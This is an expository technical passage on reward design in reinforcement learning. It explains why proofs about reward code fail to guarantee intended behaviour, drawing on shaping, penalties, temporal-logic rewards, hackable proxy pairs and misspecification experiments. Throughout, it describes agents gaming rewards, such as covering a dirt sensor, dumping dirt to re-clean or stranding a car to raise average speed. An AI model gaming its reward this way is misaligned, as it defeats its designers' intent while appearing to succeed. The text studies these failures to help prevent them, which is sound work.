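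Suppose the dirt robot's sensor misses one pile in five, so that picking up a pile earns 1 with probability 0.8. A deterministic program that rewards every pile with 0.8 gives the same expected returns, which are 0.8 for cleaning once and about 4.21 for dumping and cleaning forever. The flaky checker in the previous section passes a wrong program one time in ten, so if a pass earns 1, each resubmission earns 0.1 on average. A deterministic checker that gave every wrong program 0.1 would make resubmitting just as worthwhile. A good replacement for the flaky checker removes the incentive because its formula gives wrong programs 0.

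Proving that reward code equals a formula establishes a stronger property, but the formula can reward any behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Their reward function gives 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. The policy's return is therefore 0, and no policy can do better. If the policy never acts at random, every optimal policy behaves exactly as it does.

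For example, applying the construction to a policy that drives to a fire exit and stays there produces a reward program that leads a robot to block the exit. The program can be deterministic, return a number between −1 and 0 for every input, and match its formula. Proving all of these properties would still not rule out a robot that blocks the exit. Nobody is likely to write this program by accident, but a reasonable designer might write the dirt-counting reward.

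The construction needs a program that reads both the state and the action, so a proof that the program ignores some variable can limit which policies the program can single out. The proof can't show that the remaining policies are safe, and the dirt-counting program reads no suspicious variables.

If an engineer proves that the reward program equals a formula, any incentive-level result about the formula also holds for the program. For example, under the formula that gives 1 for each step that ends with a clean floor, cleaning once returns 10 and repeated dumping returns 5.26, so a program proved equal to that formula gives the same returns.

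### From the best-scoring policy to the trained one

An incentive-level proof describes the policies at or near the top of the ranking, and training may not produce one of them. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers understand optimization in deep reinforcement learning poorly, and that its results are often well short of the best. They cite a 2021 study of Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated running task, in which the agent found a cartwheeling motion that outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. The earlier agents must have been far from the best-scoring policy, so a proof about that policy would not have described them. This is one reason their definition of a hackable pair, which a later section explains, compares any two policies and doesn't assume that the agent finds the best one.

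A positive tolerance can sometimes close the gap. Take the robot that earns 1 for each step that ends with a clean floor, with its bin unlocked, and suppose it always does the same thing in the same state. There are then only three possible outcomes:

| Behaviour | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Cleans once and leaves the floor clean | 10 |
| Cleans and dumps forever | 5.26 |
| Never cleans | 0 |

An engineer who measures a return above 5.3 can conclude that the trained robot keeps the floor clean, regardless of how the training went. This conclusion depends on the environment model being right and on knowing the highest return a harmful policy can get, which is easy to work out with three outcomes but usually impossible in something like a racing simulator.

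The argument fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose that whenever the floor is clean, the robot has a 1 percent chance of dumping its bin. Its expected return is about 9.91, very close to the maximum, and a smaller chance of dumping would bring it closer. So for any positive tolerance, some near-best policy occasionally dumps dirt, and "never dumps" is not an incentive-level property. A condition such as "dumps on fewer than 2 percent of steps" can be one. Banihashem and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only deterministic policies. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a condition that allows no exceptions will rarely suit them.

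Training can also produce a policy that does well in the training environment and badly elsewhere. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were more keys than boxes, but the agent kept collecting keys even though most were useless. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursued a goal that was not the intended one. They distinguish it from capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation.

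Suppose the test has two boxes and ten keys, and that picking up a key or opening a box takes one step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes a key, opens a box, and repeats both steps has a return of 0.9 + 0.729 ≈ 1.63. An agent that collects all ten keys before opening a box gets 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.66. Every optimal policy in the test environment therefore opens both boxes before taking a third key. A proof of this would be correct, but the trained agent would still collect all ten keys first.

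*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy optimizes the reward as implemented, not as the designer intended. The warning about intent is sound, but "optimizes" is too strong for an agent like the key collector, which did not maximize even the implemented reward in the test. The book also recommends logging real measures of task performance separately from the training reward. For the key collector, even a perfect training log might have shown no problem, because taking every key did not hurt performance until there were keys to spare.

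## Proofs about rewards that do constrain behaviour

Some theorems do connect a reward function to the policies that maximize it, either by assuming something about the environment or by using a form of reward for which the environment doesn't matter. The best-known one, on potential-based shaping, does the latter.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping rewards, which are meant to guide an agent toward a distant goal, can distract it from that goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a bicycle got extra reward for progress toward its goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly, and never reached the goal.

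Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal and gets a bonus of 1 for each step that brings it closer and nothing for a step away. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in bonuses. Stepping forward and back forever earns a bonus on every other step, for a discounted total of 5.26. Unless reaching the goal has its own reward of more than about 3.15, the best policy never gets there.

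In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), which assigns a number to each state. On a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With discounting, the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

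The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best, and the set of policies within any given tolerance of the best doesn't change either.

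For the robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that Φ(s₀) = −3. Walking straight there earns extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which total 3 after discounting. Stepping forward and back earns 1.2 and −0.7 alternately, and standing still earns 0.3 per step. Over the long run, each of these also totals 3 after discounting. As Bahrpeyma notes, single steps around a loop can still earn a positive extra reward. However, looping gives the agent no advantage in total extra reward over other policies.

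When episodes can end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and it can depend on how and when the agent finishes. The standard fix is to set Φ to 0 in every terminal state. In the previous section, adding 0.5 to every step's reward made an agent wait forever instead of finishing for 1 point. That 0.5 is potential-based shaping with Φ = −5 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. The mistake was leaving Φ at −5 in the terminal state. Setting it to 0 there makes the shaping reward on the finishing step 5 instead of 0.5, which equals the discounted total of receiving 0.5 on that step and every step after it.

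Anyone who can see the reward code can check, without an environment model, that a bonus has this form. Potential-based shaping is therefore a rare case in which a code-level proof gives a result about incentives in every environment. The proof establishes that the shaped reward has the same best policies as the original, but it doesn't show what those policies do. Conversely, if a bonus depends only on the old state, the action and the new state, it must be potential-based to preserve the best policies for every environment and original reward (apart from rescaling the whole reward). Other bonuses can preserve the best policies in particular cases, but proving that they do takes further assumptions.

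The γ in the code must match the γ the agent is trained with. A designer might reasonably drop it and give the robot Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is +1 for each step closer and −1 for each step away. With γ = 0.9 in training, standing still then earns nothing, but stepping forward and back earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on every round trip.

Engineers sometimes want to update the potential during training, as they learn more about which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each step's extra reward is γ times the new potential of the new state, minus the old potential of the old state. Bahrpeyma warns of a bug that can arise here. Many training algorithms store past steps and reuse them later. If the code recomputes the potential of the new state but keeps the old value for the other one, the terms no longer cancel. Suppose the robot stood still in a state whose potential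 was 0 at the time and has since risen to 10. The stored step would now carry a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for doing nothing. (Recomputing both potentials is fine at any one moment, but the agent's target then keeps moving.)

The theorem doesn't show that shaping speeds up learning, or that training will find the best policy. In theory, adding a constant to the potential of every state makes no difference in a task that never ends. But according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding one measurably changed how well shaping worked for deep neural networks.

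### A robot that covers its dirt sensor

Because potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, it also preserves any fault in the original reward. Suppose a cleaning robot gets −1 for each step on which its sensor reads dirt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can clean the floor, which takes three steps, or cover the sensor, which takes one. Cleaning returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and covering returns −1, so covering is better under this reward.

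Suppose the designer trains the robot in a simulator that records the true state of the floor, and uses that state for shaping. Let Φ be −1 when the floor is dirty and 0 when it is clean. The robot that cleans gets extra rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which have a discounted sum of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1. The robot that covers its sensor leaves the dirt and gets an extra 0.1 on every step forever, which also has a discounted sum of 1.

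| Behaviour | Original return | Extra from shaping | Shaped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleans the floor | −2.71 | 1 | −1.71 |
| Covers the sensor | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Covering is better by 1.71 points in both cases. The shaping used accurate information about the floor, but by the theorem it could not change which policy is best. To make cleaning the best policy, the designer has to change the reward in a way that falls outside the theorem. An ordinary penalty of 1 for each step with real dirt on the floor would be enough, since cleaning would then return −5.42 and covering −11.

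### How large a penalty must be

Penalties are the most common way to change what the best policy does. To deter an action, a penalty must outweigh what the agent could gain from it on all later steps as well as on the same step. Suppose a robot's other rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and a collision gives a reward of −10. A collision can still be worthwhile if it gets the robot somewhere better, because at γ = 0.99 an extra point on every step is worth up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A robot that rams a door open for −10 and then earns 1 per step gets a return of −10 + 99 = 89, so ramming is the better policy if the robot would earn nothing outside the door.

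A sound condition has to compare the penalty with everything the agent could gain afterwards. Let P be the penalty, and let q be the probability that a certain action causes a collision on the current step. The other rewards can add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ), and any later collisions only lower the return. The return after taking the action is therefore at most

1 / (1 − γ) − qP.

Suppose the robot could also act in some way that never causes a collision. Its return would then be at least 0, because its other rewards are never negative. The risky action therefore can't be optimal if

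qP > 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and P = 1000, this rules out any action with more than a 10 percent chance of a collision. This is a result about incentives, and proving it requires very little knowledge of the environment.

The condition covers only the collisions that the code detects. If the robot's sensor misses half of them, the expected penalty is qP / 2, and the same P rules out only actions with a collision probability above 20 percent.

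It also covers only collisions on the step when the robot takes the action. Suppose the robot can either stay put and earn nothing, or drive onto a ramp where it earns 1 per step for 300 steps and then unavoidably crashes, after which it earns nothing. With discounting, the rewards on the ramp are worth about 95 points, and the penalty of 1000 comes so late that it shrinks to 49, so driving onto the ramp is better by 46 points. The condition doesn't rule this out, because driving onto the ramp doesn't cause a collision on that step, and once the robot is on the ramp it has no collision-free alternative.

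*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) deals with such traps by assuming a limit on the delay. If an action makes disaster unavoidable, the disaster must follow within H steps. The agent then stays in the unsafe state forever and receives −C on every step. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the safe choice is always better if

C > 1 / γᴴ − 1.

At γ = 0.99, that is about 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and 19.4 for a delay of 300. The first number is small because the agent loses C at every step, forever, and earns nothing else. The theorem assumes that each action has one certain outcome, so it doesn't directly apply to an action that is only sometimes unsafe.

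When every available action carries some risk, the necessary penalty depends on how much the risks differ. Suppose one route has a 5 percent chance of an immediate collision and another has 6 percent, with no risk afterwards. The expected penalties differ by only 0.01 × P, so P must exceed 10,000 to guarantee that the robot takes the safer route whatever else it could earn. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a sufficient penalty for tasks that end in safe or unsafe states. This penalty depends on the size of the environment and on how far the agent's choices can affect its chance of ending safely, so the designer needs to know or estimate both.

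A large penalty can also make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each step it moves, but has a 0.2 percent chance of a collision on each of those steps. With P = 1000, each step of moving is worth 1 − 2 = −1 on average, so the robot should park forever. That satisfies the collision guarantee, since no theorem about P concerns deliveries. (A designer can also keep the limit on collisions outside the reward, as a separate constraint, which a later section covers.)

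### Why discounted reward cannot express every goal

A designer who uses a penalty to discourage collisions has to choose a number and hope it is large enough. Temporal logic lets the designer state the condition itself. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs of a system with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", as in "always avoid collisions" or "eventually reach the charger". The ω-regular (omega-regular) objectives are a broader class that includes every LTL formula and consists of the conditions on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognize. The agent's goal is then to maximize the probability that its run satisfies the condition.

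Most training algorithms need rewards, so it would be useful to translate such a condition into a reward function automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) defines an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that produces a reward function from the states, the actions, the labels on transitions and the objective. The procedure doesn't receive the transition probabilities, because designers seldom know them. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximizes the reward must also maximize the probability of satisfying the objective.

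No such translation exists from LTL to discounted reward, a result the paper credits to Alur and colleagues. A small example shows why. A robot outside a building must eventually get in. It can try a faulty keypad, which opens the door with probability p on each attempt, or force the door, which works 90 percent of the time and otherwise jams the door permanently.

If p is above 0, however small, a robot that keeps trying the keypad gets in with probability 1, so it should never force the door. If p is exactly 0, the robot should force the door, because the keypad will never work. For any γ below 1, a reward function that gets the p = 0 case right must give forcing the door a strictly higher return than trying the keypad forever. But if p is above 0 and small enough, the door will almost certainly stay shut until any later rewards are negligible after discounting. The return from trying the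 keypad therefore hardly changes, and forcing the door still scores higher even though it is now wrong. The designer can't fix this by adjusting the reward to p, because the translation has to work without knowing p.

Suppose the reward is 1 for getting in and γ is 0.99. If p is 0.001, trying the keypad until it works returns only about 0.09, while forcing the door returns about 0.9.

### Reward machines and long-run averages

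The 2024 paper replaces discounted return with the limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an endless run. Getting in on the millionth step then counts as much as getting in on the first. But this doesn't fully solve the problem if the reward depends only on the current transition. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives around elsewhere forever, and its long-run average depends only on that driving. A car that does the same driving but never visits the station gets the same average under every such reward function, even though it doesn't do what the designer wants.

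The reward has to remember whether the visit has happened. A reward machine is a reward function with a finite memory: at each step it returns a reward and updates its own internal state. The coffee program in the first section worked like this, with "empty" and "carrying" as its memory. For the petrol station, a suitable program is

```
def reward(visits, at_station):
    visits = min(2, visits + int(at_station))
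    return int(visits == 1), visits
```

The program tracks whether the car has made zero, one, or at least two visits, and gives a reward of 1 on each step while the count is exactly one. The long-run average reward is therefore 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 otherwise.

The main theorem is that every ω-regular objective has an optimality-preserving translation to a limit-average reward machine. The translation combines the environment's states with the states of the objective's automaton, then finds regions where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the objective. It chooses one action for each state in such a region. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows those actions, and stops giving it if the agent departs from them. Rewarding the agent just for being in the region would not work. For example, a security robot that must keep returning to a checkpoint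 may have a region made up of the checkpoint and the hallway, and it could collect that reward while idling in the hallway forever. The chosen actions could instead take it from the hallway to the checkpoint and back.

When nobody knows which transitions are possible, the machine also records every observed transition and uses them to revise its regions, which makes its number of states grow exponentially. The machine must also read the actual states of the environment. According to the paper, earlier work showed that no translation exists if the machine receives only labels such as "at the petrol station".

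The proof shows that for every policy, not only the best ones, the long-run average reward is at most the probability of satisfying the objective. A policy with an average of 0.95 therefore satisfies the objective with probability at least 0.95, even if training stopped far short of the best policy. The result also makes strict conditions like "always avoid collisions" easier to handle, because it concerns the probability of meeting them and allows the policy to act at random.

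Nobody can observe the average over an endless run. The first million steps have no effect on it, so good behaviour during those steps proves nothing about the average. Learning has a similar problem. The paper's algorithm solves a series of ordinary discounted problems with γ closer and closer to 1, and with probability 1 it produces only optimal policies from some round onwards. But it gives no bound on when that round comes, and earlier work had proved that no algorithm can give such a bound in general. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can see the full state.

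Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, take a more practical approach. They use formulas that describe finite runs, and each formula has a value between 0 and 1 that measures how well a run satisfies it. They compile the formula into a monitor that issues rewards during training, and prove that the value the monitor stores equals the formula's value. This proves that the code computes the formula correctly, but not which behaviour the rewards encourage, because the agent maximizes the sum of the rewards over all steps rather than that value.

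The value of the formula "eventually b" is the highest level of b reached so far. In a run of 20 steps, one policy reaches 0.6 at once and stays there. Another stays at 0 for ten steps, then reaches 1 and stays there for the remaining ten. If the monitor's value is the reward on each step, the first policy earns 12 and the second earns 10, even without discounting. The formula ranks the second policy higher, but an agent trained on this reward has reason to choose the first.

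Their monitors treat safety formulas differently. Once the agent violates one, for example by running a red light, its reward stays at zero or a negative constant for the rest of the run. If that constant is zero, behaviour that is certain to violate the formula can't score higher than safe behaviour that earns some reward, but behaviour that only risks a violation can. For example, if a car's risky route has a 50 percent chance of a violation and otherwise earns 1 per step, it averages 0.5 per step, which is more than a safe route that earns 0.4.

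### An inequality between reward weights

In a one-step task, the agent acts once and the episode ends. With no later states to consider, one might expect that comparing rewards is enough to determine the incentives. RLVR often has this form, with the whole answer treated as a single action. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to argue that their reward excludes a particular failure.

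Researchers took true theorems, removed one condition from each, which usually makes the statement false, and trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples. For instance, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without "greater than 2", the statement becomes "if n is prime, then n is odd", and 2 is a counterexample. A program checks whether an answer satisfies each remaining hypothesis, here that n is prime, and whether the conclusion fails.

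Their "dense" reward gives 0.25 for the share of hypotheses satisfied, 0.65 if the conclusion fails, and 0.10 for correct format. It subtracts 0.30 if the model gives up by answering NONE, and 1 if the answer doesn't run as code. A "sparse" version gives 1 if the conclusion fails and subtracts 1 for an answer that doesn't run. For the example about primes, the two versions give these rewards:

| Answer | Prime? | Conclusion fails? | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
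| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | No | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0 |
| 9 | No | No | 0.10 | 0 |
| NONE | – | – | −0.20 | 0 |

Zouak and colleagues wanted to exclude a failure in which an answer, such as 7, satisfies every hypothesis but leaves the conclusion true. Such an answer earns 0.35, while any well-formed answer that makes the conclusion false earns at least 0.75. They write that this inequality "structurally precludes" the failure.

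For a model that always knows the right answer, they are correct. It would earn 1.00 on every false statement, so the best-scoring policy never gives an answer like 7. But a real model is often unsure. Suppose it knows an answer that satisfies the hypotheses and leaves the conclusion true, which earns a sure 0.35. It could instead try an answer that satisfies none of the hypotheses but makes the conclusion fail with probability p. That earns 0.75 if it works and 0.10 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

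0.75p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.65p.

This exceeds 0.35 only if p is above 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.385. Below that, the model does better with the answer the weights were supposed to exclude.

A reward of 0.75 is the lowest for making the conclusion fail. If a successful attempt would be a full counterexample, worth 1.00, and a failed one would still earn 0.10, the break-even chance of success falls to about 0.278. If the ambitious answer might not run as code, it rises to about two in three. If the attempt is sure to satisfy the hypotheses, it earns either 1.00 or 0.35, so trying is always at least as good as not trying. The incentive for the failure therefore depends on whether looking for a real counterexample risks violating the hypotheses, which cannot be determined from the inequality.

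The experiment fits this calculation. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned by imitating counterexamples, and 31 percent of its answers satisfied the hypotheses but left the conclusion true. Zouak and colleagues report that after training with the dense reward, many of the remaining errors were of this type. Some may have been left over from the imitation stage, so the result doesn't prove that the reward encouraged them. The inequality supports the narrower claim they make elsewhere, that the weights prevent such answers from dominating.

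The same arithmetic favours another kind of wrong answer, one that makes the conclusion fail but breaks a hypothesis, like 8 in the example. Such an answer is often easy to find and is certain to earn 0.75. Attempting a full counterexample, which might turn out like 7, has a higher expected reward only if the probability of success is above about 0.615. The sparse reward, as the paper defines it, doesn't depend on the hypotheses, so it is the same for 8 as for 2. After training with either reward, roughly one answer in ten made the conclusion fail but broke a hypothesis.

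The dense reward also makes giving up a bad choice, because NONE earns −0.20 and any correctly formatted answer that runs earns at least 0.10. Under the sparse reward, NONE and a wrong answer both earn 0, so a model that doubts its answer loses nothing by giving up. Penalizing NONE seems harmless in training, where nearly every statement is false. Zouak and colleagues also tested the models on 347 true theorems, which have no counterexamples. With the same style of prompt as in training, models trained on the dense reward recognized 33 percent of them as true, averaged over four training runs, compared with 66 percent for the sparse reward. The two groups found counterexamples to false statements about equally often.

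## When the specification leaves out something that matters

The dense reward at the end of the previous section penalizes a model for answering NONE. That suits a designer who gives the model only false statements, for which NONE is never the right answer, but not one who also wants the model to recognize true theorems. Both could use the same program, and a proof that NONE always earns −0.20 would be equally valid for both.

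### One proof, two sets of wishes

The argument works for any reward program. If the designers' goals change but the code, specification and proof stay the same, the proof is still valid because it doesn't refer to those goals. But a reward that suited the old goals may not suit the new ones. A proof about the code therefore can't establish that a reward is adequate, because the same proof is valid whether the reward is adequate or not.

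The dirt robot with the locked bin led to a similar conclusion, but there the environment changed. Here the environment stays the same too, and so do the best-scoring policies. Even a complete incentive-level proof, which lists everything a best-scoring agent might do, can't tell a designer whether those are the right things to do. Adequacy is a relation between the reward and the intended objective, and a proof can only cover it if somebody writes the objective down. (A later section examines attempts to write down more of it.)

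### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues study this relation by treating the intended objective as a second reward function, the true reward. The agent trains on the other one, the proxy. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, form a hackable pair if the agent has two available policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An unchanged return counts as neither a rise nor a fall, so a reward that is always 0 is unhackable with every other reward. Whether a pair is hackable also depends on the environment and on which policies are available.

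"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point, so the true values are [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. If the robot never acts at random, it has eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean. A policy with a higher proxy score gains at least 1 true point from the attic and bedroom, and it loses at most 1 by leaving the kitchen dirty. A higher proxy score therefore never comes with a lower true score, so this pair of reward functions is unhackable.

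If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. The proxy and the true reward are then a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2.

Getting the values slightly wrong can have the same effect as leaving a room out. If the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

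Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any one of the details included. This works for rooms of equal value but not in general. Suppose the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 3, 2 and 1.5, and their proxy values are 3, 2 and 0. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but leaving it out still changes the ranking. The proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, 3 to 2, while their true values are 3 and 3.5. This happens because the kitchen's true value is greater than the 1-point difference between the attic and the bedroom. The exact test is to look for two sets of rooms that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. With 20 rooms, there are about a million sets and more than 500 billion pairs of sets.

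An unhackable proxy can still lead to poor work. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that never cleans the kitchen earns the full 2 points.

### Why random choice breaks the safe case

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Compare two policies:

| Probability of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
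| 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Without random choice, the robot could only improve its proxy score by whole rooms, and one room was enough to offset a neglected kitchen. Random choice lets it improve the score by half a room while neglecting the kitchen completely.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either one is trivial, meaning every policy in the set has the same return under it, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception,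 but the theorem includes and needs both. For example, doubling every reward gives an equivalent reward function, as does potential-based shaping in a task that never ends.

The theorem's condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies within any positive tolerance of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore applies even to an agent that trains almost to the optimum or acts at random only 1 percent of the time. If an omission changes how any two policies in the set compare, even from a strict ranking to a tie, the proxy is either hackable or trivial.

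The proof relies on return being linear. Suppose the robot never cleans the bedroom, cleans the attic with probability x and cleans the kitchen with probability y. The true return is x + y and the proxy return is x. On a graph of y against x, policies with equal proxy returns lie on a vertical line, and policies with equal true returns lie on a diagonal line. The two lines through (0.5, 0.5) divide the nearby policies into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher than at (0.5, 0.5) and the true return is lower. For example, the policy at (0.6, 0.3) has a proxy return of 0.6 instead of 0.5 and a true return of 0.9 instead of 1.

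In longer tasks, the coordinates are visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Return is linear in these counts too, so policies with equal returns still lie on flat surfaces. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes in a policy's action probabilities can move its visit counts in every direction the environment permits. If the two surfaces cross, some policy lies in the bad wedge. The pair of rewards can be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both returns rise in the same direction. Because return is linear, rewards that agree around one policy agree on all policies, so they are equivalent.

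*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, by examining how each return changes when the policy changes slightly. This method also covers errors in the environment model. If the model and reality rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An incentive-level proof that uses such a model can therefore be wrong about which of two policies is better, even if the reward is exactly what the designers want.

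### When there are only finitely many policies

The outlook is better if the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, as when the environment is finite and the agent never acts at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its negative and stop when the ranking first changes. In the three-room example, the rewards can start at [1, 1, 1], with only the kitchen's reward being lowered. Lowering it from 1 towards 0 breaks some ties, such as the one between the attic and the kitchen, but reverses no ranking. At 0, cleaning the kitchen doesn't affect the score. Below 0, it lowers the score and the pair is hackable.

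The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition the proof needs, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. When there are only two policies, their visit counts always lie on one line. Any proxy then ranks the two policies in the true order (making it equivalent), in the reverse order (hackable) or as equal (trivial).

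The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but its construction starts from the true reward, so a designer who has forgotten the kitchen can't follow it. Even a designer who knows the true reward may be unable to simplify it as intended. Suppose the family doesn't mind a dirty attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. If the reward is a sum over rooms, the designer can make the attic irrelevant in that case only by giving it a value of 0, which makes it irrelevant in every other case too.

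### Omitted attributes and scarce resources

A pair is hackable if even one harmful change of policy exists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an agent keeps optimizing an incomplete objective. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent can't increase them all indefinitely. The proxy increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the agent raises the proxy as high as possible.

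Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is that their squares add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose each of these starts at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. If the system shifts resources evenly, this is what happens:

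| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together. After the halfway point, the system reduces diversity and well-being by more than it increases revenue and engagement. A proof that the code correctly sums revenue and engagement is valid in every row.

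The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which optimizing a proxy can make the final result arbitrarily bad. Roughly, the condition is that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing the proxy to the limit brings utility to that level or below, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

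The recommendation example fits the model only if no attribute can fall below zero, because a sum of squares grows with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Under that condition, the damage is bad but limited, stopping at 14.14.

Optimizing a proxy that omits an attribute can do unlimited damage. Suppose there are two attributes, A and D, which both start at 0. Utility is A + D, the proxy is A, and the resource limit is eᴬ + eᴰ ≤ 2. A stays below ln 2 (about 0.693) however far D falls. When D is −3, A can be 0.668, and utility is −2.33. If D falls to −10, A can rise by only another 0.025, and utility drops to −9.31. An agent that maximizes only A keeps making this trade.

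The theorem assumes that the agent may change the omitted attributes and that nobody changes the proxy. If the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. A person can also replace the proxy as the situation changes. Revenue and engagement are a good proxy in the first row of the table, where they are scarce, but a bad one after the second row. Replacing the proxy only works if the agent doesn't destroy resources for no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent might do so, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

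### Nine flawed rewards in simulation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments on misspecified rewards. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly, when networks above a certain size adopted a different kind of behaviour.

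Two of the five proxies left out a factor that mattered. The COVID proxy counted health and the economy but not the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would probably have been unpopular. The insulin proxy counted the patient's health risk but not the price of treatment. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 0.32 dollars, so the money saved by preventing one visit would buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose.

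In a traffic case, the true reward depended on average journey time and the proxy on average speed. Suppose one of ten cars is waiting on a ramp to join the highway. If it joins, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 25, which raises the average speed to 22.5, but the tenth car never arrives. The larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp.

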